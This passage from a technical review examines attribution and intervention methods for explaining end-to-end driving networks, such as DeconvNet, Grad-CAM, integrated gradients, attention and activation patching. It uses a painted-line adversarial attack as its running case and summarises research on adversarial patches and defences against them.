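They start with a small network that has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer with many filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, and all its weights are random numbers with an average of zero. Consider one patch y of the image. Let w be a filter and v the weight that connects its activation at this patch to the chosen output. Each method fills in the patch by adding up filters:

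plain gradient: Σ v · w, over filters with w · y > 0

DeconvNet: Σ max(0, v) · w, over all filters

guided backpropagation: Σ max(0, v) · w, over filters with w · y > 0

In the plain gradient, v is negative as often as it is positive, so the terms largely cancel and leave noise. DeconvNet uses only positive weights, but it includes all the filters, which point in every direction and also cancel. In guided backpropagation nothing cancels in the direction of the patch. The weights are positive, and the filters that remain all have something in common with y because they responded to it. If c is the standard deviation of the filter weights, the average contribution of a filter before multiplying by v is

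c / √(2π) · y / ‖y‖

This is the patch itself, apart from its scale. With enough filters, reassembling the patches therefore approximately restores the picture. The result doesn't depend on which output we started from.

Max-pooling makes DeconvNet behave much like guided backpropagation. The largest activation in a group usually comes from an active unit, so the switches indicate which filters responded to the patch, and DeconvNet's sum approximates that of guided backpropagation. The approximation is imperfect because a group can contain several active units or none. Nie and colleagues suggest that this may cause the odd textures in DeconvNet images.

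In a trained network, the filters no longer point in all directions. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out and the recovery is only partial. The result looks like a drawing of the image's outlines with some of the background missing. Nie and colleagues also found that the weights leading to different units in the first fully connected layer of their trained network had very similar distributions. They argue this is why the picture hardly changes with the class.

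Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. In a random three-layer network with 256 filters, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture of a cat. When they added max-pooling, DeconvNet produced one too. In VGG-16, a much deeper classifier that uses max-pooling, both methods reproduced fine details of the input even with random weights.

They then tested a trained VGG-16 on 10,000 photographs. For each photograph, they chose two classes at random and compared the images that each method produced for them. The plain gradient images differed far more between classes than those from the other two methods. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient image changed considerably, but the DeconvNet image stayed almost the same and so gave hardly any sign of the error.

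The objection would be that the painted lines appear in the projection because they are high-contrast edges in the photograph, so adding them would have changed the projection even if they had no effect on the steering. However, Nie and colleagues started their projections from class outputs, not from activations in a middle layer, and their argument about DeconvNet also depends on max-pooling.

### A driving network without max-pooling

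Codevilla and colleagues list no pooling layers in the driving network, which shrinks its feature maps by moving the filters two steps at a time instead. Boloor and colleagues likewise describe a backward pass through the ReLUs, the batch normalisation and the filters, with no pooling to undo. If these descriptions are complete, there are no switches. Once the network is trained, its batch normalisation normally uses fixed numbers too. The whole path from the fifth block down to the pixels is then a fixed function D:

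deconvolution image = D( A(x) )

Here x is the camera frame and A(x) is the set of 200 chosen activations with their positions. The frame affects the picture only by determining which activations are strongest and how strong they are. Two frames with the same 200 activations would give the same picture, however different they looked. Springenberg and colleagues similarly note that, for their own network without max-pooling, DeconvNet in theory does not need an input image.

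Without switches, DeconvNet cannot copy the outlines of the painted lines from the frame, which considerably weakens the image-recovery objection. The lack of switches also makes any similarity between the projections of the painted lines and the curb somewhat more interesting, because it has to come from their activations. With max-pooling, it could have come from the outlines in the frames.

But the positions of the activations can account for much of it. The filter sizes and steps that Codevilla and colleagues give imply that each activation in the fifth block depends on a 29 × 29 pixel square of the 200 × 88 image, and that neighbouring squares are eight pixels apart. The projection of an activation stays within its square, so a row of strong activations along a painted line will produce a band along that line, even if each activation projects to a meaningless smudge. A row along a curb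 will produce a similar band. The picture shows where the strong activations are, but similar bands could come from quite different filters.

The method may also work poorly at this depth. Springenberg and colleagues trained a network with 12 convolutional layers and no pooling on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without switches, DeconvNet produced clear patterns for the first three layers but no sharp, recognisable structure for higher ones. They explain that the method can reconstruct the one fairly specific pattern that a unit in a low layer responds to, but that units in higher layers respond to many versions of a pattern, so no single picture represents them.

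The fifth block of the driving network probably falls between the layers where DeconvNet worked and the deeper ones where it did not. In the ImageNet network, a unit in the third layer depends on a square of 19 × 19 pixels and one in the fourth on 51 × 51. The driving network's 29 × 29 is closer to the layers where DeconvNet worked, but the block is further from them by number of layers. DeconvNet's problem with deeper layers is also a better reason for avoiding the deepest blocks than their small number of active units.

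Guided backpropagation would probably have given sharper pictures, since Springenberg and colleagues found that it worked well in high layers without switches. But according to Nie and colleagues, it recovers the input even without max-pooling, so using it would have brought back the objection that the picture mostly shows the outlines in the frame.

Boloor and colleagues could have tested the claim without deconvolution images, because it is about activations, which they already had. Each of the 200 activations belongs to one of the fifth block's 128 filters. They could have counted how many came from each filter in every frame, then compared the counts between frames without regard to position. If the claim is right, the counts for the painted lines should be closer to those for the left-hand bend than to those for the unmarked right-hand bend.

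Such a comparison needs a realistic baseline, such as the overlap between frames with harmless lines and the left-hand bend. If that overlap were also 60 units, an overlap of 60 would mean little. Chance is too low a baseline. Two frames that each activated 200 of 25,000 units at random would share only about 200² / 25,000 = 1.6 units, but real frames will share many more because some filters probably respond strongly to almost any road.

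### What the images can support

The grey-square experiment is also the best evidence for DeconvNet. When the square covered the region that appeared in the projection, that feature map's activity fell sharply. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the projection corresponds to the part of the image that excites the map. Their networks had max-pooling, so the result may not carry over fully to the driving network, but there too a projection has to fall within the small square of the image that produced the activation. It is therefore reasonable to accept that the painted lines, or something very close to them, produced many of the strongest activations in the fifth block.

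The lines seem to have produced stronger responses there than the yellow line did. This is a real finding, because they could have made the car crash while producing only weak activations, for example by hiding the yellow line. If the car was in the same position in both frames of the right-hand bend, the lines also caused the whole change in steering. But this doesn't show that the two effects are connected, because the lines could have changed the strongest activations and the steering separately.

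Researchers can also test the curb explanation on the network itself, most simply with the original method of Zeiler and Fergus. For each filter that responds strongly to the painted lines, they would collect its nine strongest activations across many frames of ordinary driving. If most of those frames show a curb where the filter responded, the filter plausibly detects curbs. If they also show shadows, lane markings and the edges of buildings there, it more likely detects long edges in general.

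If the curb explanation is right, the response of these filters should also vary with the pattern. It should be strongest for lines at 90 to 115 degrees and weak for harmless lines, and the car should steer furthest left in the frames with the strongest response. Boloor and colleagues logged the camera image and the steering in every frame, so these tests need no new driving if the logs still exist. Even a close match would only be a correlation.

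The deconvolution images show only that, in one frame of one successful attack, the painted lines replaced the yellow line among the features that most strongly activated the fifth block. It is an assumption that these activations turned the car, and a plausible hypothesis that they represent a curb. Boloor and colleagues conclude that patterns which mimic important road features are very likely to succeed, but a single pair of lines on one bend cannot support such a general rule. Their practical advice, to train driving networks on more varied examples, depends much less on the curb explanation. It would also make sense if the network were reacting to unfamiliar dark bands or to edges at a certain angle.

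## Other attribution methods and tests of whether they can be trusted

Boloor and colleagues made their deconvolution images from strong activations in a middle layer, without accounting for how the network used those activations to steer. Researchers have applied four other attribution methods to driving models, two of which start from the network's output.

| Method | What it computes | Does the map depend on the steering or path? |
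|---|---|---|
| VisualBackProp | Product of average activations, layer by layer | No |
| Attention map | Weights with which the model combines parts of its input | Partly |
| Grad-CAM | Activations, weighted by their average effect on the output | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Effect of each pixel on the output, averaged between a reference image and the real one | Yes |

A map explains a model's driving only if it is faithful, meaning that changing the parts it highlights affects the driving much more than changing other parts does. Researchers have to test this by changing the input or the network and measuring what happens, because looking at the map can't show whether it is faithful.

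### Attention compared with removing an object

A transformer, the type of network in many recent planners, represents its input as a set of tokens. In each layer it updates every token with a weighted average:

update = Σ αⱼ · vⱼ

The attention weights αⱼ add up to 1, and vⱼ holds information from token j. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, because each weight is multiplied by its vⱼ. If v were a single number, a token with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 would add 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2 would add 0.4. Later layers can then amplify or cancel either contribution.

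Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, measured how well attention identifies the objects that affect a planner. They used PlanT 2.0, which receives a road map and a list of nearby objects instead of camera images. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn and calculated

R = max( Δv / 2.0 m/s, Δpath / 1.5 m )

Here Δv is the change in planned speed, and Δpath is the average distance between the paths planned with and without the object. An object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1. The two divisors allow for noise, because PlanT's output changes slightly when the same objects appear in a different order.

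They then ranked the objects by attention and selected those above the first sharp drop. These are the results when they summed attention over the whole network:

| Scene | Relevant objects found: one in scene | Relevant objects found: two in scene | Single selected object was relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane, straight | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Multi-lane, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
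| Single-lane, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Multi-lane, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The last column comes from a stricter definition of a sharp drop than the other two, so no single setting achieved all these figures.

On a straight single-lane road, attention identified nearly every relevant object because it tended to select the vehicle ahead, usually the only one that could matter there. But in almost three quarters of cases, removing the selected vehicle made too little difference for it to count as relevant. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that attention tends to select the vehicle ahead because PlanT was trained to imitate a program that sets its speed by that vehicle. A camera-based network might similarly give high attention to places on the road where useful cues usually appear, so high attention on a painted line would not show that the line made the car turn.

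The comparison may somewhat understate how well attention identifies relevant objects. An object that changed the planned speed by 1.5 m/s counted as irrelevant, although some of that change could have been a real effect of the object. Removing one object at a time also misses cases where either of two vehicles alone would slow the car.

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network with attention to predict steering from camera images. According to *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), some regions in the network's attention maps had no real influence on its output, so Kim and Canny grouped the highlighted points into clusters and filtered out the clusters that did not affect the output.

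Some attention maps are also unreadable. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (Porres, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the activation maps of CIL++, a camera-based driving model trained by imitation, were "far from human-readable" even when the model drove perfectly. An unreadable map is therefore not evidence that a model drives badly or ignores the road.

Porres and colleagues made attention maps more intuitive by adding a training loss term that penalised differences between the model's attention and masks of vehicles, pedestrians, signs, lane markings and road borders. The model also drove better, especially when training data were scarce. But such a model highlights road borders partly because it was trained to, so a bright curb in its attention map would be weak evidence that the curb affected the steering.

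Vision-language driving models can also give a reason in words, such as "slowing for the pedestrian". *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested whether such reasons affect the planned path by inserting five different ones into two driving models, AlpaMayo-1.5 and OpenREAD. As long as the models had the camera images, their paths hardly changed. Removing the reason also made little difference. The test used only one scene. GridDriver's planner did respond to text warnings, so the influence of text probably varies between models. Still, a model's written reason, such as avoiding a curb, would not establish why it turned.

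*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) adds a control to this kind of test by replacing the reason with meaningless text of the same length. This separates the effect of the reason's content from the effect of having any text there.

### VisualBackProp and the shift test

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) developed *VisualBackProp* at Nvidia to debug steering networks while they run. The method averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer into one map. It enlarges the deepest map to the size of the one from the layer before and multiplies the two, position by position. It repeats this with the product, layer by layer, until it reaches the image, then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. A location is bright in the final map only if it had strong activations in every layer.

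For a pixel with value x, this amounts to

φ = c · x · Σ over paths ( product of the activations a along each path )

A path is a chain of connections from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, and c is a constant. The researchers' full measure of a pixel's contribution also includes the weight of each connection. VisualBackProp leaves out these weights to save computation, so its maps don't show whether an activation raises or lowers the activations it feeds into. Like the deconvolution images, the maps don't depend on the fully connected layers that produce the steering.

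Because the method doesn't use the network's steering output, its maps need a separate test. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, ran one on PilotNet, Nvidia's network for steering from a front camera. PilotNet outputs 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn. They divided each image into the background and a part containing all the pixels above a threshold in the map, plus a 30-pixel margin around them.

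They then shifted the highlighted part sideways, left the background in place and recorded the change in steering. They did the same with only the background and with the whole image, and took the median change over 200 images. Shifting the highlighted part changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

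This is stronger evidence than a heat map because it measures the steering after an intervention. Moving the background serves as a control, since it should also have disturbed the steering if PilotNet were merely reacting to cut edges and displaced pixels. A sideways shift also suits this network. Its training images included simulated off-centre views, with the steering adjusted to bring the car back, so it had learned to respond to where things lie in the image.

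The wide margin weakens the result. It turns a line one pixel wide into a band 61 pixels wide. Bojarski and colleagues say only that they chose its size empirically, and they do not report how much of the image the highlighted part covered. If it included most of the road, moving it was almost the same as moving the whole image, and the test provides little evidence about the map's accuracy. Moving randomly chosen regions of the same total area would have shown how much it mattered which regions the map highlighted.

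An experimenter could apply the test to the painted-line study, starting with the frame in which the steering was −0.18. Moving only the lines would expose some road, which the experimenter could fill in using the simulator's render of the same view without paint. Moving everything except the lines would measure the effect of the background, and moving the whole image would measure the total effect, to compare with the two separate effects. The imitation network did not train on shifted images, so the experimenter would first have to check that it responds sensibly when the whole unmarked image moves.

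The test needs a version without the lines because they might cause the same left turn wherever they lie in the image. Moving them would then produce a flat curve, even though removing them would change the steering by as much as 0.76. If the steering change grew with the shift, that would mean the network uses the lines' position, as it might use the position of a curb or a lane marking.

One of PilotNet's maps highlighted lane lines and the bases of cars but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. The angle of the strongest black lines is uncertain, but if they lay across the road, they too were nearly horizontal in the image until the car was close. The imitation network would then have reacted strongly to a kind of line that barely showed up in PilotNet's map, though a single picture from another network is weak evidence.

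### Steering compared with a class

A classifier gives each class a score, and an attribution marks the evidence for or against one class. With two classes, a score of zero is usually the boundary between them, so it makes sense to explain why the score is above or below it. Steering is a continuous output and has no such boundary. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) generally advise against applying methods designed for classifiers to continuous outputs without adapting them. They argue that researchers should choose a reference value that suits the question.

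For the right-hand bend, we can compare the steering value of −0.18 with 0 to study why the car turned slightly left instead of going straight, or with +0.58 to study what the painted lines changed. A region could matter a great deal for one comparison and hardly at all for the other.

Grad-CAM starts from an output s and measures how much each feature map affects it:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j)

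map(i, j) = max( 0, Σ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j) )

Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of feature map k at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions. *Semantic Label Reduction Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) applied the method to a steering network.

Dropping the negative values in the second formula leaves the evidence for a class when the model is a classifier, but for steering, where positive means right, it leaves only the regions that push the car to the right. Suppose the painted lines produce an activation of 2 in a map with α = −0.05, and the yellow centre line produces 3 in a map with α = +0.02. Their contributions are −0.10 and +0.06. Grad-CAM would highlight the yellow line and leave out the painted lines, although the painted lines have the larger effect. To find what turned the car left, a researcher has to apply Grad-CAM to −s instead of s.

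Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. A map from the fifth block of the imitation network would have only 22 × 9 cells, so it could easily blur the paint and the centre line beside it.

Integrated gradients gives every pixel its own share. It takes a reference image x′, changes it gradually into the real image x and averages the gradient along the way:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xᵢ dt

Σ Rᵢ = s(x) − s(x′)

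The gradient is taken at x′ + t(x − x′). The shares add up to the difference between the model's outputs at x and x′, so they have the same unit as the steering output.

The choice of reference image can decide the result. A black image is a common choice, but a black pixel then has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and receives a share of exactly zero, so pure black lines would get no attribution even if they had caused the crash. The same frame without the lines would be a much better reference. If the car was in the same position in both frames, the shares would add up to −0.76 and fall only on the pixels that the paint changed. They would show which parts of the lines mattered most, but could not test whether the paint mattered. Even with this reference, as Letzgus and colleagues point out, the method uses only images on the straight path between the reference and the real image, which here are frames with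 partly faded paint.

These methods explain one number at a time, but newer planners output a whole path, so researchers first have to reduce the path to a single number. *TuringPAI* (2026) applied integrated gradients to planned paths across seven camera views, but compared the maps only by eye. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) describes another problem that arises when a later step discards part of the network's output. For example, a network might output two numbers that the software uses only to compute a direction. The pairs (3, 4) and (6, 8) give the same direction, so an attribution for the raw numbers could highlight a region that has no effect on the car's heading.

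### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, introduced a quick test of whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned. The experimenter replaces the trained weights with random ones and makes the map again. The network can no longer do its task, so a map that explained its decisions should change. The experimenter can randomise all the weights at once, one layer after another, or in a single layer while keeping the others unchanged.

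*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM produced maps that did not depend on the network's weights. By contrast, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomizing the last layer of an image classifier completely changed its integrated gradients maps, and their rank correlation with the original maps fell close to zero.

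VisualBackProp would partly fail the test by design, because randomising the layers after the last convolution cannot change its map. A method can pass and still be wrong, because a map may depend on the weights without showing what determines the output. Results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct answer. There, guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test.

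A similar experiment could test whether attribution methods can support the curb explanation. Researchers could train one network to steer by the curb and another by the centre line, using the same images, and check whether an attribution method can distinguish them. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports, citing earlier research, that Grad-CAM sometimes highlights road edges that the driving policy never used. Because road edges are prominent in most driving images, a method with that fault could make almost any steering network appear to follow curbs.

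### Deleting and inserting parts of the image

A deletion test removes the regions that an attribution map highlights, starting with the brightest, and records how quickly the model's output changes. An insertion test starts from a blank image, adds the regions in the same order, and records how quickly the original output returns.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, adapted both ideas to planners with six cameras. They looked for a set of regions S with a high value of

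F(S) = −λ₁ · ‖y(S) − y‖ + λ₂ · ‖y(without S) − y‖

where y is the original path, y(S) is the path when the planner receives only the regions in S, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. A good explanation is therefore enough to reproduce the path, and removing it changes the path a lot. Like the absolute steering difference in the pattern searches, this distance ignores direction, so it doesn't separate regions that pull the path left from those that pull it right.

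To save time, their search ranks large groups of neighbouring regions first, then the regions within each group. They compared it with RISE, which tries random masks, and EAGLE, a slower and more exhaustive search. The table gives scores for insertion, where higher is better, and deletion, where lower is better.

| Planner | RISE: insertion / deletion | Coarse-to-fine search: insertion / deletion | EAGLE: insertion / deletion |
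|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.652 / 0.424 | 0.769 / 0.210 | 0.813 / 0.151 |
| UniAD | 0.735 / 0.340 | 0.776 / 0.154 | 0.876 / 0.153 |
| GenAD | 0.594 / 0.252 | 0.778 / 0.109 | 0.836 / 0.082 |

Yang, Liu and colleagues say their method is much closer to EAGLE than to RISE on every measure, but it is closer to RISE for insertion on UniAD. A bigger concern is that the search chooses regions by keeping and removing them, and the test scores the result the same way, with the same masks. The scores therefore show that the search found regions that do well under this masking, but not that the planner relies on them in an unmasked image.

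The maps did contain information about risk. The researchers used how concentrated each map was, within and across cameras, to predict whether the planned path would hit something in the recorded scene. Given one frame with a collision and one without, this prediction ranked the collision frame higher about 77% of the time, compared with 55 to 64% for predictions based on the number and layout of visible objects. Such a warning signal can be useful even if it doesn't identify the cause of any particular collision. The study included no adversarial patterns.

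Masks also create images unlike anything in the training data. When a grey block covers a car, the planner's path may change because the car is hidden or because the block looks like an unfamiliar object on the road. This problem is especially serious for painted lines, since a plain block pasted over a line is also an unfamiliar pattern that could disturb the steering.

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, tried to avoid abnormal inputs by removing objects with an image generator that fills the gap with plausible background. They edited 210 front-camera frames from nuScenes and measured how far each removal moved the path planned by Alpamayo 1, a vision-language driving model. The edited images look natural, but the researchers also blanked out the other cameras and gave the model a single still image, which is also an abnormal input.

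The results varied a lot between runs, because the model samples its paths at random. Over three runs with different random seeds, only 39.7% of the objects ranked among a scene's three most influential stayed in the top three. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. A single removal is therefore weak evidence for a model of this type. An experimenter would have to average over many runs and compare the effect of removing an object with the difference between two runs on the same unedited image.

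The imitation network in the painted-line study presumably gives the same output for the same image, speed and command. The study's simulator can also render the road without the lines, so a deletion test there needs neither masks nor an image generator.

### Patches that heat maps miss and patches they help to find

An adversarial patch can be designed to change a classifier's answer without showing up in the heat map. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018), by Subramanya and colleagues, begins with an ordinary patch in the corner of a photograph. Grad-CAM for the wrong class highlights such a patch strongly, which reveals the cause of the error. The researchers then added a second term to the objective of the search:

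minimise over the patch: (loss for the wrong class) + λ · (heat at the patch)

The attack optimizes a patch to make the classifier choose the wrong class and also to reduce the Grad-CAM values at the patch's location. Since nothing else in the image has changed, the patch must be the cause of the error, and a Grad-CAM map that doesn't highlight it is wrong.

This example shows that investigators cannot rule out a pattern as the cause of a crash because a heat map leaves it dark. Boloor and colleagues did not design their black lines to avoid any attribution method, but the sign problem in Grad-CAM or a black reference image in integrated gradients could still hide a painted line unintentionally.

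Attribution maps can also help locate a patch. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) presents ADAV, a defence against patches that make a detector miss the objects in a scene. ADAV looks for a patch only when the detector's output differs greatly from its output half a second earlier, which suggests that a patch has come into view. It then uses guided backpropagation to find the pixels that contributed most to the difference, covers the most suspicious areas with a neutral colour and runs the detector again.

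| Size of patch | Attacked frames flagged | Flagged frames that were attacked |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.8 times the original size | 95% | 83% |
| Less than 0.8 times the original size | 52% | 71% |

These detection rates come from the comparison over time, before ADAV calculates any attribution. The evidence for the attribution step is the detector's accuracy after ADAV covers the suspicious areas. On a standard scale from 0 to 1, the patches reduced accuracy from 0.46 to 0.22, and ADAV raised it to 0.36, recovering 58% of the loss. Covering the wrong areas would hardly have recovered that much, so the maps must often have located the patch, although Mu does not report how often.

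But much of this may have been possible without attribution. A competing defence, which smooths areas of fine, noisy texture without using the detector, raised accuracy to 0.30. It lowered accuracy on clean videos more than ADAV did, to 0.38 compared with 0.44. Guided backpropagation tends to reproduce strong edges in the image, which helps when the target is a large, busy patch. ADAV looks for dense clusters of suspicious pixels in squares of 20 × 20, and a thin painted line might never form such a cluster.

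## Changing the scene or the internal features to test a cause

Attribution methods leave the network unchanged and infer from its activations or gradients what determined the output. Intervention methods change the scene or the network's internal features and measure the output again. This gives stronger evidence, because things that occur together in ordinary driving need not be causally connected. On the left-hand bend in the painted-line study, for example, the network could have been following either the curb or the centre line. Removing the curb and leaving the centre line in place can show which one it was following.

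Interventions need controls because they measure the effect of every change, including those the experimenter didn't intend.

### Four kinds of intervention

Let x be the camera image, h the activations of one layer and g the part of the network above that layer. With speed and route command held constant, the steering is s = g(h).

| Intervention | What the experimenter does | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
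| Counterfactual edit | Changes one thing in the image, which gives x′ | s(x′) − s(x) |
| Activation patching | Copies selected activations hₖ′ from a run on another image | g(h with hₖ′ in place of hₖ) − g(h) |
| Feature suppression | Weakens or removes one feature | g(h − λ · zⱼ · dⱼ) − g(h) |
| Feature steering | Strengthens one feature | g(h + α · dⱼ) − g(h) |

The "features" in the last two rows usually come from a sparse autoencoder. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so suppressing it would disturb them all. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the layer's activations as a sum:

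h ≈ b + Σ zⱼ · dⱼ

Here zⱼ is the activation of feature j, which is zero for most features in any one image, and b is a constant. The feature's direction, dⱼ, is a fixed list of numbers with one entry for each unit in the layer. For example, if a layer has two units with activations (3, 1), and a feature with direction (1, 0.5) has an activation of 2, removing the feature completely (λ = 1) subtracts 2 × (1, 0.5) and leaves (1, 0). A λ between 0 and 1 only weakens the feature.

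Researchers can also remove a direction without an autoencoder. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which deals with written words that mislead image classifiers, uses

h′ = h − α · max(0, c) · v, with c = ⟨h, v⟩ / ‖v‖²

where v is the direction and c measures how strongly h points along it. For the driving network, v could be the average difference between activations with and without a curb in view.

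### Copying activations between two frames

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure for language models, but it works the same way for images. The researcher runs the network on one input and saves its activations, then runs it on a second input, replaces some activations with the saved ones and records how the output changes.

Patching could directly test Boloor and colleagues' assumption that the 200 strongest activations in the fifth block dominate the steering. An experimenter could run the network on the unmarked right-hand bend, overwrite those 200 activations with their values from the painted frame, and calculate how much of the change in steering comes across:

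T = (s_patched − 0.58) / (−0.18 − 0.58)

If the steering falls only to +0.50, T is 11% and the assumption is wrong, whereas a fall to −0.10 gives a T of 89%. Patching the whole fifth block would give a T of 100% whatever the explanation, because everything the later layers receive from the camera passes through it. A useful comparison is to patch 200 other active units, picked at random.

The direction of copying affects which causes the test reveals. Suppose the network turns right only if it detects the yellow line and detects no barrier on the right, and the paint both hides the line and resembles a barrier. Copying either change into the unmarked run stops the right turn, which reveals both causes. Undoing only one change in the painted run does not restore the turn, because the other still prevents it. An experimenter who only undid changes one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.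 If either detecting the line or detecting no barrier were enough for a right turn, undoing one change would restore the turn, but copying one into the unmarked run would not stop it.

Patching locates only activations that differ between the two inputs, so the choice of frames matters. Comparing harmful lines with harmless ones comes much closer to finding what makes lines harmful than comparing painted lines with an unmarked road, which finds whatever reacts to dark paint.

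A small effect doesn't prove that a component is unimportant, either. Heimersheim and Nanda describe language models in which other components take over when researchers disable one, in one case making up about 70% of the lost effect. Nobody seems to have checked whether the driving network does this.

### Edited street scenes and a single-camera planner

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) combines counterfactual edits with feature steering. Its planner, SMTS, receives one front-camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and a route intent (straight, left or right). A single token, the query, initially contains only the past motion and the intent. Four transformer blocks then add information from the image. The planner uses the final query to produce 50 candidate paths, predicts the error of each and selects the one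 with the lowest predicted error.

The planner gets all its image information through the query's 384 numbers, so the query is a convenient place to intervene. Gagvani and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder that encodes the query as 384 features, at most 24 of which are active at a time.

Because the query starts out with the motion and the intent, its features might have depended very little on the image. To check, the researchers ran 9,000 images with every combination of three intents and two motion histories (standing still and driving steadily at about 6 m/s), and split the variance of the features by source:

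| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in interaction with intent, motion or both | 18.5% |
| Intent alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Intent and motion in interaction | 16.9% |

So about a third of the variance depends at least partly on the image. An interaction would arise if, for example, a red light changed a feature more when the car was moving than when it was standing still. The shares also depend on the inputs chosen, and a wider range of speeds would probably have raised motion's share. The imitation network in the painted-line study is simpler in this respect, because all the variance in its fifth block comes from the image.

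An object detector listed what was in each scene, a vision-language model proposed one plausible change, and an image generator made the edit. From 1,000 scenes, this process produced 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green light turned red, 46 with an added stop sign and 145 with an added pedestrian. Past motion and intent stayed the same. In the published examples, a red light changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop, an added stop sign shortened the path, and added pedestrians shortened it or added braking.

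Some edits changed too much of the scene, and others had too little effect. In one, the generator added an oddly placed stop sign but also warped the scene and deleted the parked cars, so any braking could have had several causes. In another, a clearly visible stop sign barely shortened the path.

### Features that respond and features that cause

For each of the features that responded most to an edit, Gagvani and colleagues then compared the average change in the feature's activation with the change in braking when they increased that feature directly. This comparison matters most for the curb explanation. If a red light raises a feature, and the feature contributes to braking, raising it on its own should increase braking.

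The two directions agreed in 61% of cases, and the correlation between the sizes was 0.172. If increases and decreases were equally common, the directions would agree in 50% of cases by chance. The correlation means that a feature's response to the edit accounts for about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking (0.172² ≈ 0.03). The paper's text doesn't give the number of features compared, but it would take about 130 independent ones to distinguish such a correlation from zero. Gagvani and colleagues call the alignment moderate, though "weak" would be more accurate, and they acknowledge that some features respond to the edits without a clear corresponding effect on braking.

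The comparison may understate the link. The researchers measured responses in the edited scenes but steered each feature in the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active, and a feature's effect may differ between these two sets of scenes. A red light also changes many features together, and some may affect braking only in combination. But the average responses include only "successful" edits. If that means edits after which the car braked, the selection could have made the link look stronger.

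They also compared each feature's ordinary correlation with the planned path, over unedited scenes, with the effect of increasing it. This covered 270 features:

| Measure of the path | Directions agree | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final sideways position | 59.7% | 0.686 | 0.349 |
| Braking | 56.7% | 0.434 | 0.368 |
| Curvature | 40.3% | −0.289 | −0.025 |

Sideways position is the closest of these to leaving the lane. Its ordinary correlation is 0.686, but its rank correlation is only half as large, which suggests that a few features with very large effects account for much of the higher figure. For curvature, ordinary correlation predicted the direction less accurately than chance.

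If all we know about a feature in this planner is that it becomes more active when a stop sign appears, the 61% figure raises the chance that the feature increases braking from about 50% to about 61%. The curb explanation makes the same kind of inference, from the painted lines strongly activating the fifth block to those activations turning the car. We can reasonably use responses like these to choose which features to test, but we still need to run the tests.

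Increasing feature 137 raised braking in every scene tested, and feature 326 shifted the path sideways in a consistent direction in 95% of scenes. These are the best of 340 active features, so their effects would probably be somewhat smaller in new scenes. Still, a camera-based planner can evidently contain individual features that shift the car's path sideways.

Work on language models has found a similar gap. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features on how well they detect a pattern in the input and how well they promote the matching words in the output. Few features scored high on both. Features that detected input patterns were common in the first half of the network, and features that drove the output were common in the last third. The middle layers scored low on both. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering the language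 model's output two to three times as successful. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that choosing features by statistical scores alone gives suboptimal steering. The driving network is much smaller and of a different type, but its fifth block is also some way from the output, so features there may well detect edges without determining how the car responds to them.

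### Removing features before the scoring stage

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) chose features by their effect on the output. They worked mainly with a planner from the GTRS family, which uses separate output heads to predict whether each candidate path would meet requirements such as avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights. They placed a sparse autoencoder directly before these heads, where a short list of activations represents each candidate path.

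Testing every feature by removing it and running the network again would have taken too long, so they started with attribution patching, a quick approximation. For output head fₕ and feature i, it calculates

∂fₕ/∂zᵢ · (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)

where z̄ᵢ is the feature's average over the dataset. One backward pass gives this value for all the features at once. For the most promising ones, they then carried out real activation patching, which sets the feature to its average and measures the change:

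average of | fₕ(z) − fₕ(z with z̄ᵢ in place of zᵢ) |

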